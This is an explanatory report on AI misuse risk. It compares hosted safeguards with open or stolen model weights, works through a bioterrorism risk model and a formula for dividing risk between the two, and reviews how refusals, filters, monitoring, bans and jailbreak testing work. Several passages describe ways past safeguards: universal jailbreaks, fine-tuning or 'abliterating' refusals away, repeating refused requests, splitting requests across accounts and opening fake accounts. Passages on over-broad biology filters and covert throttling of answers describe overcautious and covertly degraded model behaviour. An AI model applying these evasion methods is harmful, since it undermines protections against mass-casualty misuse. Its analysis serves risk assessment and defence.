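# Closed-model safeguards and uncontrolled weights in estimates of AI misuse risk

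## Closed models, open weights and stolen weights

Developers make large AI models available in two main ways. They can keep a model on their own computers and let people send it requests, as Anthropic does with Claude, or publish it as a file that anyone may download and run, as DeepSeek and Alibaba have done. Most protections against misuse depend on every request passing through the developer's computers, so they don't work when someone else runs the file, whether the developer published it or it was taken without consent. Any estimate of how likely AI is to help someone cause mass death therefore depends a good deal on what the estimators assume about who has the file.

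### What the file contains

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, stored in a file, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer passes enormous quantities of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and whoever has them can run the model, study it or change it.

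People usually change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples. A clinic might fine-tune a model to write medical notes in its house style. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to stop refusing requests.

Running a large model still takes hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, needs eight high-end graphics chips even in a compressed form. These cost at least $200,000, not including servers. At full precision, the chips cost about $300,000. The paper's main point is that publishing a model's weights does not automatically make the model usable. However, renting the same machines from a cloud company is often easier than buying them, and the smallest models in DeepSeek's R1 family run on a personal computer. The need for hardware might stop a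 lone amateur from running the largest models, but it would be a minor obstacle for a well-funded group and a negligible one for a state.

### Two paths for a request

A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. When someone asks it for help with a biological weapon, the request travels over the internet to the developer's servers, usually under an account. Software there can screen the request before the model processes it, often using a classifier, a smaller model that sorts dangerous text from harmless text. The main model may then decline to answer because of refusal training, which teaches it to turn down harmful requests. If it does answer, a second classifier can check the output. The developer can also keep records, look for suspicious patterns across many conversations and close the account.

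Refusal training changes the model's weights, but everything else in that sequence is a hosted safeguard, which works only while the developer controls the service.

People often get past these defences with prompts called jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. Testers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hosting a model gives its developer a chance to notice a jailbreak and patch it for every user at once.

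Now suppose the same person has downloaded an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published. The model runs on a machine that this person owns or rents, so requests don't pass through any of the developer's software. The model may still refuse, because its refusal training is built into the weights. But the user can fine-tune the refusals away at low cost, or download a copy that somebody else has already altered to stop it refusing, usually labeled "abliterated" or "uncensored". Sometimes repeating the request is enough. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks and reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the model occasionally refused, but complied after testers repeated the request a few times.

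Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs the model for them, sometimes the developer itself, instead of downloading the weights. That company can filter and monitor use as it likes, as the Chinese developer Z.ai can on its own service. These safeguards work for ordinary users, but a person planning an attack can avoid them by running the weights somewhere else.

### What stays behind when the weights leave

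Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, draws the contrast from the side of counter-terrorism. The developer of a hosted model can restrict it or take it away, and can see who is using it and for what, while nobody can recall a downloadable file. Protection by protection, the difference looks like this:

| Protection | While the developer hosts the model | Once others hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
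| Refusal training | The model declines many harmful requests | Remains in the weights, but the holder can remove it |
| Input and output filters | Classifiers screen requests and answers | Gone, or easy to switch off if they came with the download |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for abuse across accounts | Gone |
| Identity checks and bans | The developer chooses its users and can shut them out | Gone; there is no account to close |
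| Patches | One fix reaches every user | Holders can ignore the new version and keep the old one |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Impossible; removing the download page only slows the spread |

Filters that come with downloadable weights are more useful than the table suggests. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that anyone can easily disable them, but that they still help against accidents and unsophisticated users, and that honest companies can build them into products. However, the concern about catastrophic misuse is mostly about more determined people.

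The table also leaves out data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material from the data before training. This protects against misuse because users can't extract knowledge that the model never learned. AISI counts filtering among the two most important techniques for open-weight models, although it is hard to do well on data from the whole web.

### How a capability gets out

Uncontrolled weights are weights that are outside the developer's control for any reason. By far the most common reason is that the developer published them. A developer that chooses to release weights has time to prepare. Before OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned versions of them for harmful purposes to see how dangerous a hostile user could make them. It reported that these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Other developers do much less to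 prepare. One company's release can also weaken another's safeguards, because banning a misuser from a closed model has little effect once an open-weight model can do the same things.

Weights can also leak if an employee passes them on or an outside partner breaks the conditions under which it received them. One copy on a public file-sharing network has much the same effect as an open release, except that the developer had no chance to prepare for it.

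Model weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but that is weak reassurance because a competent intelligence service would not announce its success. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that places both companies at or just below the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, enough to keep out criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers. A stolen model could be worse than a published one of equal ability, because nobody had prepared it for release and because thieves have no reputation or customers to lose. But a government that steals a model has good reason to keep the copy to itself, so theft may add only one new owner, whereas publication makes the model available to everyone.

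Distillation copies a capability without copying the weights, by training another model to imitate a large number of a strong model's answers. Developers do this openly with their own models, which is how DeepSeek made the small versions of R1 that fit on a personal computer. A competitor can try the same thing on a closed model through its ordinary public service, and can then publish the weights of the resulting model. Hosted safeguards offer some protection against this, because the requests have to pass through the developer's servers, where monitoring may detect the unusual traffic.

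### Degrees of access

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels, from models that no outsider can use, through gradual release and various kinds of hosted access, to downloadable weights and full openness. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy and distinguishes downloads open to anyone from gated ones. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune a model while keeping the weights on their own servers.

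Developers can also open a model in stages. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a staged release in which trusted partners or the public first use the model through the developer's service. The developer watches for dangerous behaviour, perhaps adds more safety training, and publishes the weights only if it is confident the risk is minimal. A more recent proposal, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), would sort users into tiers by purpose and have regulators, instead of developers, run the tiers.

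Licences also vary. Meta attaches conditions to its Llama models, which is one reason to call them "open-weight" rather than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Licence terms can shape what companies do with a model, but they would probably not stop someone who intends mass murder.

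*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that policy should stop treating open and closed as the only two options, and for most purposes that seems right. For misuse, though, releasing the weights matters much more than any other step toward openness. Before release, a developer that has misjudged its model can narrow access again the next day. Afterwards, it can ask sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to take the model down, which deters casual users, and it can publish a safer and better model in the hope that people switch, but anyone who saved the old weights still has them. Even a gated download depends on every recipient keeping the weights private.

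### Where things stand in late 2026

The strongest models available to the public are closed. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that Raschka (2026) used to compare releases over time in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag depends on what is measured, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer one for hacking ability.

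These figures compare only public releases, and the leading laboratories have better models in-house. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than anything they sell and are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. On December 5 the two companies said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption, but that these weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public (ABC News, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses*, 2026).

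The employees who spoke to Mills worried mainly about whether humans can control these unreleased models, but the models also matter to the separate problem of misuse. Members of the public cannot jailbreak a model kept in-house because they cannot send it requests. A thief could still copy the weights, however, and one who succeeded would have the strongest model in existence without waiting for open-weight developers to catch up.

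### The question

Catastrophic misuse here means the deliberate use of AI to cause mass death or comparable damage. Studies set the threshold for catastrophe at different points, so an estimate means little without its threshold. Such a catastrophe requires several things to happen in turn. First, a sufficiently capable model has to exist. Someone who wants to do harm then has to get its help, either by beating the safeguards of a hosted model or by running weights that no longer have any. That help has to provide uplift, which means it raises the person's chance of success above what it would be with books, search engines and other existing tools. Finally, the attacker has to carry out the plan, with whatever materials, money and skill it demands.

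People who worry about misuse disagree about which part of this sequence matters most. Someone who thinks hosted safeguards mostly hold will expect risk to jump when weights are released or stolen. A reader of FAR.AI's results might reply that determined people can already get what they want from closed models, so publishing a similar model changes less than it seems to. They disagree about marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Even small additions can matter, because they can accumulate over many releases. Others doubt that access is the bottleneck. If the hard part of a biological attack is the laboratory work, then running a model without safeguards on a private server may help an attacker only slightly.

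People who hold these positions can make very different risk estimates for the same open-weight release. Which step determines how large the risk of catastrophic misuse becomes?

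## How an estimate divides misuse risk between closed access and uncontrolled weights

Putting a number on each step of an attack is one way to find out which step matters most. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), by a researcher at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies the governance of advanced AI, does this for one kind of attack. One person, or a group of up to five acting for no state or organisation, makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti's model has no number for how the attacker got hold of the AI, so anyone who wants to divide the risk between closed models and uncontrolled weights has to add that step. A short formula can do this once it is clear what risk is being divided.

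### Six numbers multiplied together

The model produces expected deaths a year. This is an average over many possible years, most of which would have no attack at all:

number of people × laboratory success × practical success × intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths

The first four numbers differ between people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. An arrow in the table shows how Righetti changes a number if AI becomes much better at helping with the work. The last row is the product of the four above it.

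| | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an attack in a year | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

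Righetti estimated the number of people by starting with American graduates, keeping those who could afford the equipment, which might cost $10,000 to $100,000, and scaling the result up to the world. This is one of the firmer parts of the model.

The chance of laboratory success is much less certain. This is the chance that someone with a working laboratory and no interference from the police could make a known virus about as difficult as influenza. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a trained biologist would struggle with a virus outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could manage with online material. Success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that among would-be attackers who put in a month of work, about a third would last three months and only 8% a year. AI would therefore have to help novices succeed quickly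 to greatly increase the number who succeed.

Practical success covers obtaining materials, keeping the work hidden and releasing the virus. There is no direct data on this, so Righetti looked at how often people pull off other difficult crimes. Individuals who sought biological agents got them in 10 of 48 recorded attempts, while 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. (Righetti's summary tables label this row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the figures are success rates.)

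Intent is the number of people per million who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make such a weapon. Righetti's reference points include roughly two comparable cases among STEM graduates in thirty years, and the publicly listed plots to assassinate American presidents. For biologists, the 90% range is 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of a hundred. Public evidence probably won't narrow that range, though private intelligence might.

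Righetti uses the same values for the last two numbers whoever the attacker is. A released virus has about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, because known strains may not spread well among people today and the attacker may pick the wrong one. An epidemic kills about 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million, based on natural outbreaks.

Together, these numbers give a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year without new AI, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Expected deaths are about 2,000 a year. Righetti calculated these figures from 100,000 random draws across the input ranges, so the 0.15% differs slightly from the 0.16% you get by multiplying the central guesses.

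### What better AI changes

Righetti's main AI scenario assumes the results of two imagined studies. A randomised trial finds that AI enables ten more in every hundred STEM graduates to make an influenza virus within three months, and a panel of judges rates attack plans made with AI help as "satisfactory". The yearly risk then rises to 1.05% (also given as 1.0%), with a range from 0.15% to almost 13%, and expected deaths to about 14,000 a year.

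In the table, biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk before the change and about a fifth afterwards. Nearly nine-tenths of the added risk comes from people without a biology doctorate, because there are so many of them. They would also rely most on the AI, so the risk depends heavily on whether they can get a model that will help.

Almost half of the increase comes from Righetti's guess that intent will double among people without a biology doctorate, because more of them will try if they know that AI has made success more likely. If intent doesn't change, multiplying the central guesses gives about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%. One reviewer considered raising intent but decided it was too speculative, and two others made a similar point.

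Righetti asked eleven reviewers for estimates: six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, with a range of 0.1% to 3.3% for the second figure, and their expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, so their agreement with those estimates is weaker evidence than if they had not seen them. They also disagreed with each other so much that some of their ranges did not overlap.

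All of these figures are for risk before mitigation. In the imagined laboratory trial, participants use versions of the models that answer dangerous questions without refusing, while the comparison group has the internet and AI of roughly 2023 quality. So the 1.05% is the risk if everyone who wants unrestricted help can get it, whether from a model whose safeguards have been removed or from a closed model with no working safeguards. A developer that successfully controls access would lower the risk below that figure.

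Access control would mainly change laboratory success, because novices would lose the AI's help, and intent, if fewer people expected to succeed. It could also change practical success, since AI may help with planning. Righetti does not change that number in the AI scenario because two effects roughly cancel: AI makes planning easier, but the extra people who get through the laboratory stage are less able than those who would have got through without it. Access control would not change how many people can afford the equipment. It would affect the last two numbers only in a more severe scenario, where AI or another tool also helps identify new dangerous viruses. For that scenario, Righetti raises the chance of an epidemic to 30% and the deaths to 10 million, which gives a yearly risk of 1.3% and 52,000 expected deaths.

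The model covers only lone attackers, not states or organised groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological agents before turning to sarin gas. It also leaves out anthrax, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI of this ability. That seems right, although the lower bound itself has a very wide range.

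### What a larger survey adds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, put a broader question to more people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports how 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters rated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. That death toll is ten times Righetti's threshold, but the question is not limited to lone attackers. The two sources are not independent, because Righetti worked on both and used the survey's answers as evidence for several numbers in the GovAI model.

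The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. The second scenario would be far more alarming, yet it produced the lower estimate, so differences of a quarter of a percentage point in this survey are probably noise.

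The institute collected these forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' score only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey then implied a risk five times the baseline.

Forecasters in a second survey by the institute gave a lower estimate. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that these 77 forecasters put the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, even though o3 had passed the test months before. The comparison is rough because this was a different group and the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. It still suggests that people may overstate how much a future result would alarm them.

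The forecasters then learned the results of a laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better than novices with only the internet. Among those who answered again, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and the forecasters also gave estimates for a repeat with stronger results. Their median would be 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The 1.3% figure is very close to the earlier survey's answer for half of non-experts. So the two surveys agree reasonably well about the danger of an AI that actually makes novices capable, but differ about how much a written test reveals.

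The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also reports a 0.3% figure, but this is the experts' estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030. Their estimate for 2050 is 2%. Both cover several years, while the figures above are for one year.

### How far the survey separates the safeguards

Experts in the first survey also estimated the risk if governments and companies took precautions, which is directly relevant to closed and open weights. The median expert thought precautions would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to the baseline.

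The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* bases the 0.4% figure on two sets of measures combined. One set requires leading models to have closed weights and adds protections against jailbreaks. Under the other, major economies would require companies that make custom DNA to check their customers and screen orders for suspicious sequences. The summary's headline finding mentions the jailbreak protections and the screening but not the closed weights, so a reader could easily mistake 0.4% for the effect of better safeguards on models that remain open.

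The combined figure can't show how much closed weights contributed. AI had added 0.95 points of risk, and the two sets of measures together removed 0.85 of them. If each set alone would cut the added risk by the same proportion, each would remove about two-thirds of it. But screening might account for nearly all of the reduction, because it can stop a novice whichever model the novice used. Or the AI measures might account for nearly all of it. The experts' answer is consistent with all three cases.

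Even a separate figure for the AI measures would not isolate the effect of open weights, because it would combine the effects of closing the weights and blocking jailbreaks, and each does little good without the other.

### A formula for the split

This dependence is easy to write down. The following formula is an illustration, not a published estimate:

added risk = H[w + (1 − w)q]

H is the risk that AI would add if everyone had unrestricted help from it. The chance that comparable weights, meaning weights good enough to provide that help, are freely available in a given year is w. The share of misuse that gets past the safeguards on closed models is q. If comparable weights are available, attackers can download them, so the full risk H applies. Otherwise, attackers have to use closed models, and only the share q gets through.

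Righetti's rounded figures give a rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, so H is 0.85 percentage points. The values of w and q here are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose there is an even chance of comparable open weights (w = 0.5) and a tenth of misuse gets past closed safeguards (q = 0.1). The bracket is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the added risk is 0.85 × 0.55, or about 0.47 percentage points.

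| Case | w | q | Added risk in a year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Closed safeguards leak a tenth as much | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Comparable open weights half as likely | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| No comparable open weights | 0 | 0.1 | 0.085 |

With Righetti's figure of 12,000 extra deaths a year, the starting case comes to about 6,600. Making closed safeguards ten times better would lower that only to about 6,100, while halving w, the chance of comparable open weights, would lower it to 3,900, a cut of about 40%. Even perfect safeguards on every closed model would help only as much as lowering w from 50% to about 44%.

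The ranking depends on q being small. If 60% of misuse got past closed safeguards, the added risk with w at 0.5 would be 0.68 points. Halving w would then reduce it only to about 0.60, while lowering q to 10% would reduce it to 0.47. The effect of open weights in the formula is H × w × (1 − q), which approaches zero as q approaches 1, so anyone who concludes from FAR.AI's jailbreaks that open release changes little is assuming a high q. But the number of known jailbreaks does not determine q, because the developer may still notice the user and close the account.

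Open weights also add less risk than closed models if comparable open weights are rarely available. With q at 0.1, closed models contribute more of the risk once w falls below about 9%. The chance that comparable weights are available in a given year depends mostly on how far open models lag behind closed ones and on when closed models first reach the dangerous level.

The overall size of the risk depends mainly on H, because w and q only divide it up. With the reviewers' medians, H is 0.5 points instead of 0.85, and the starting case falls from 0.47 to 0.28. Righetti's own range for the added risk is about 0.1 to 10 points, which would put the starting case anywhere between 0.06 and 5.5. With q at 0.1, going from no comparable open weights to certain availability multiplies the added risk by ten. That is a large effect for a single policy choice, but it is smaller than the roughly hundredfold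 uncertainty about how dangerous unrestricted help would be.

### Adding theft

Including stolen weights in the same formula takes two more numbers, the chance of theft and the share of would-be attackers who get to use the stolen copy. To isolate the effect of theft, suppose that no comparable weights are public (w = 0) and that q is still 0.1. The added risk before any theft is then 0.085 points.

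Now suppose a thief has a 30% chance of taking the weights during the year and would let 1% of would-be attackers use them. A tenth of those attackers would have got past the closed safeguards anyway, so the theft makes a difference only for the other nine-tenths. It adds 0.85 × 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.002 points. If the copy spreads to everyone instead, the 1% becomes 100% and the theft adds about 0.23 points, which brings the total to roughly 0.31.

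Security that halved the chance of theft would halve either figure, but the figures differ a hundredfold depending on whether the stolen copy spreads. For this kind of attack, theft by an intelligence service that keeps the weights to itself is therefore a much smaller problem than theft by someone who posts them online, even if the intelligence service is far more likely to succeed.

### What the formula leaves out

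The biggest omission is the harm a thief does directly. H comes from a model of lone attackers, so the 0.002 points count only the lone attackers whom a thief supplies with the stolen AI model. A government or criminal group that steals a leading AI model might use it for its own weapons programme or cyberattacks, and Righetti's model covers neither. The small figure is therefore not evidence that theft by a state is harmless.

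The formula also treats its terms as independent, which they aren't. Anyone patient enough to spend a year on laboratory work is probably patient enough to try many jailbreaks. In the forecasts that Righetti used, people willing to put in at least six months accounted for 85% of the expected successes among STEM graduates working without advanced AI. If such people are also better at getting past safeguards, q should be higher than the share of harmful requests that get answered, because the requests that matter come from unusually determined users. Detection has the opposite effect, because someone who has to make hundreds of attempts on a hosted service gives the developer many chances to notice.

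The terms can move together in other ways. A more capable closed model raises H and can also raise w through distillation. Weights that are easy to download might also raise intent. Righetti's doubling of intent depends on people expecting AI to help them succeed, and they would have less reason to expect that if closed models reliably refused and no comparable model were available elsewhere.

Availability is also a matter of degree. An open model below the dangerous level may still give part of the help, so the true risk in a year without comparable weights is higher than the formula suggests. H has a related problem, since Righetti measures it against AI of about 2023 quality. Open models have improved a great deal since then, so some of the added risk may already be here, and not all of H should be attributed to a new release.

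Because the formula covers one year at a time, it also leaves out the value of delay. If open models reach a dangerous level a year after closed ones, w is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. Closed weights then prevent most of the first year's added risk and none of the second's. The delay is more valuable if governments use the time to improve order screening or vaccines.

H depends on every barrier that an attacker still faces after getting the AI's help. Righetti's estimate assumes that DNA screening remains patchy and mostly voluntary. If mandatory screening halved every attacker's chance of practical success, the baseline risk and H would both halve, and so would every added-risk figure above, whether the attacker used a closed model, a download or a stolen copy.

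## What refusal, monitoring and account bans do in closed models

The 10% used above for the share of misuse that gets past closed models' safeguards is only an illustration. The real share depends on how many attackers give up before they get useful help. These safeguards can reduce risk without being unbeatable, as long as getting past them takes more time or risk of exposure than most attackers will accept.

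### Opening an account

A developer can ask users to verify their identity and can block access from countries under sanctions. Identity checks tie each request to a real person, which may deter people who worry about the police, and they make it harder for banned users to return. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that people can use stolen identities or get past country blocks with software that hides their location. Honest users lose some time and privacy, and those with good reason to stay anonymous may lose access altogether. In July 2025 the forum still classed identity checks as a proposed technique, although every member's safety framework already included refusal training and automated monitoring.

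Identity checks can also give some users more access. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable, which is open to the public and has strict safeguards, and as Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is only for organisations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Once a virologist has shown who she is, her access no longer depends on whether her questions sound suspicious. A lone novice would probably fail this kind of vetting, but a state weapons programme working through a genuine laboratory might pass.

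### Refusals, filters and a weaker model

Refusal training stops people who ask directly and don't try hard to get around it. It misses people who use jailbreaks or lie about their purpose, and it sometimes turns away a student or a doctor with a legitimate question. Filters add a second obstacle, but they can miss a dangerous request split into harmless-looking pieces or spread over several accounts. Filters also slow answers and block some legitimate science.

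When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it made the filters deliberately broad. If they detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. An attacker who triggers the filters can still get an answer, subject to the weaker model's own safeguards, but loses any extra help the stronger model could have given.

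Fewer than 5% of sessions involved one of these fallbacks, and most people never saw one. But biologists could hardly use the model for their work because, as Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had blocked almost all biology questions. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday questions about symptoms, test results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. In cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 interrupts users of Anthropic's coding tool about 60% less often than Fable 5 did, partly because Anthropic changed its policy and now lets the public model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them.

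Filters on a popular service flag far more honest people than attackers. Suppose one session in a million comes from someone planning an attack. A filter that flags 5% of sessions would flag about 50,000 innocent sessions for every attacker it caught. A developer therefore can't treat a single flag as evidence of bad intent.

Developers can also respond to a flag without telling the user. The Frontier Model Forum describes an experimental technique in which the service slows its answers or makes them useless once someone seems to want help with a weapon. This could waste an attacker's time, but it could also badly mislead an honest researcher. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a similar policy, which secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, after developers accused the company of sabotage.

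### Review, bans and patches

Reviewing an account's history can reveal a pattern that no single message would show, such as weeks of probing around one dangerous topic. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that responds to repeated suspicious requests with a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In the worst cases, one of the developer's employees reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.

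Bans work best against someone who needs many attempts and can't easily get another account. They work less well against organisations. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation is often done through thousands of fake accounts. A would-be bioterrorist working alone is unlikely to manage that, but any ban is less effective if weak identity checks let the banned user open another account.

Monitoring also requires records, which many customers don't want the developer to keep. Anthropic at first required 30 days of data retention for everyone who used Fable 5, including businesses. It has since let eligible business customers use the model with no retention while it builds a system to store the records on the customer's own cloud. In the meantime, Anthropic has less to review if an employee of one of these customers misuses the model.

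Refusals and monitoring can conflict. Attackers who are refused outright learn that they need a different approach, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that this may make their later attempts harder to detect. A developer might learn more by letting a suspicious conversation continue, but it would risk giving real help.

Developers patch jailbreaks after someone discovers them. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. It pays people who report jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. Patching does not stop a jailbreak that its inventor keeps private. It can also make the service worse for honest users, because a filter that blocks the new jailbreak may also block some legitimate requests.

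### Measuring strength in hours

Testers usually measure these defences by how long a skilled person takes to defeat them. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reports that its experts found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. The forbidden answers they obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one model, while another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours to defeat and required a new jailbreak.

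| Safeguards tested | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two models | Biology | Universal jailbreak in 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later | Biology | Universal jailbreak in over 7 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Cyber | Universal jailbreak in 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, public bounty | Cyber | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours |

The fortyfold increase between the first two rows is progress, but it comes from one pair of models in one of the best-defended subjects. The institute found much weaker protection elsewhere, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company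 puts into them, so one can infer little about how well protected a model is from the fact that it is closed.

Outside tests matter because they can expose weaknesses in a developer's safeguards. OpenAI described the safeguards on GPT-5.5 as its strongest to date. The Decoder reports that the UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its defences, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

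The result for Fable 5 looks much better, but it comes from a bounty programme that paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, and a thousand hours spread over many people of varying skill is not comparable to seven hours of work by one expert. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first test. In another test, an outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful cyber requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. That is good evidence of protection against someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet, but weaker evidence of protection against someone who keeps trying.

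Hours of expert effort are an imperfect measure. A novice would need far longer than an expert to invent a jailbreak, but hardly any time to use one that somebody has posted. Automation may also make expert hours less informative. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring jailbreaks by severity instead. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). This is closer to what matters for catastrophic misuse, because a jailbreak that only produces what weaker models already provide adds little risk. It also leaves more room for judgement. Anthropic later said it had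 found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is a weaker claim than that nobody had broken the safeguards.

### From effort to a risk figure

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse. In the first, the developer argues that the model isn't capable of giving dangerous help. In the second, which Clymer and colleagues work through, the developer accepts that the model is capable and relies on safeguards.

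In the example, experts write a set of requests representative of those an attacker would need to make. The developer then pays a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, to get the model to answer them. The developer records how many requests each tester has succeeded with after a given amount of time. Each answer counts for more the closer it comes to what an unrestricted model would give.

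The developer measures bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have lost one and adds a time penalty. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't try, such as using a stolen identity.

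The next step is to compare this effort with how long attackers are willing to persist. The expected harm in a year is

attempts × harm from each success × average chance of success

where the average runs over how long different attackers keep going. Experts estimate how the chance of success grows with time, first with no AI and then with an unrestricted model. The safeguards stretch the second curve. Suppose an attacker with an unrestricted model sends Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for all those requests takes another E(r) days, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success. Some people will have given up by then. Subtracting the harm expected without the model gives the risk that the safeguarded model adds.

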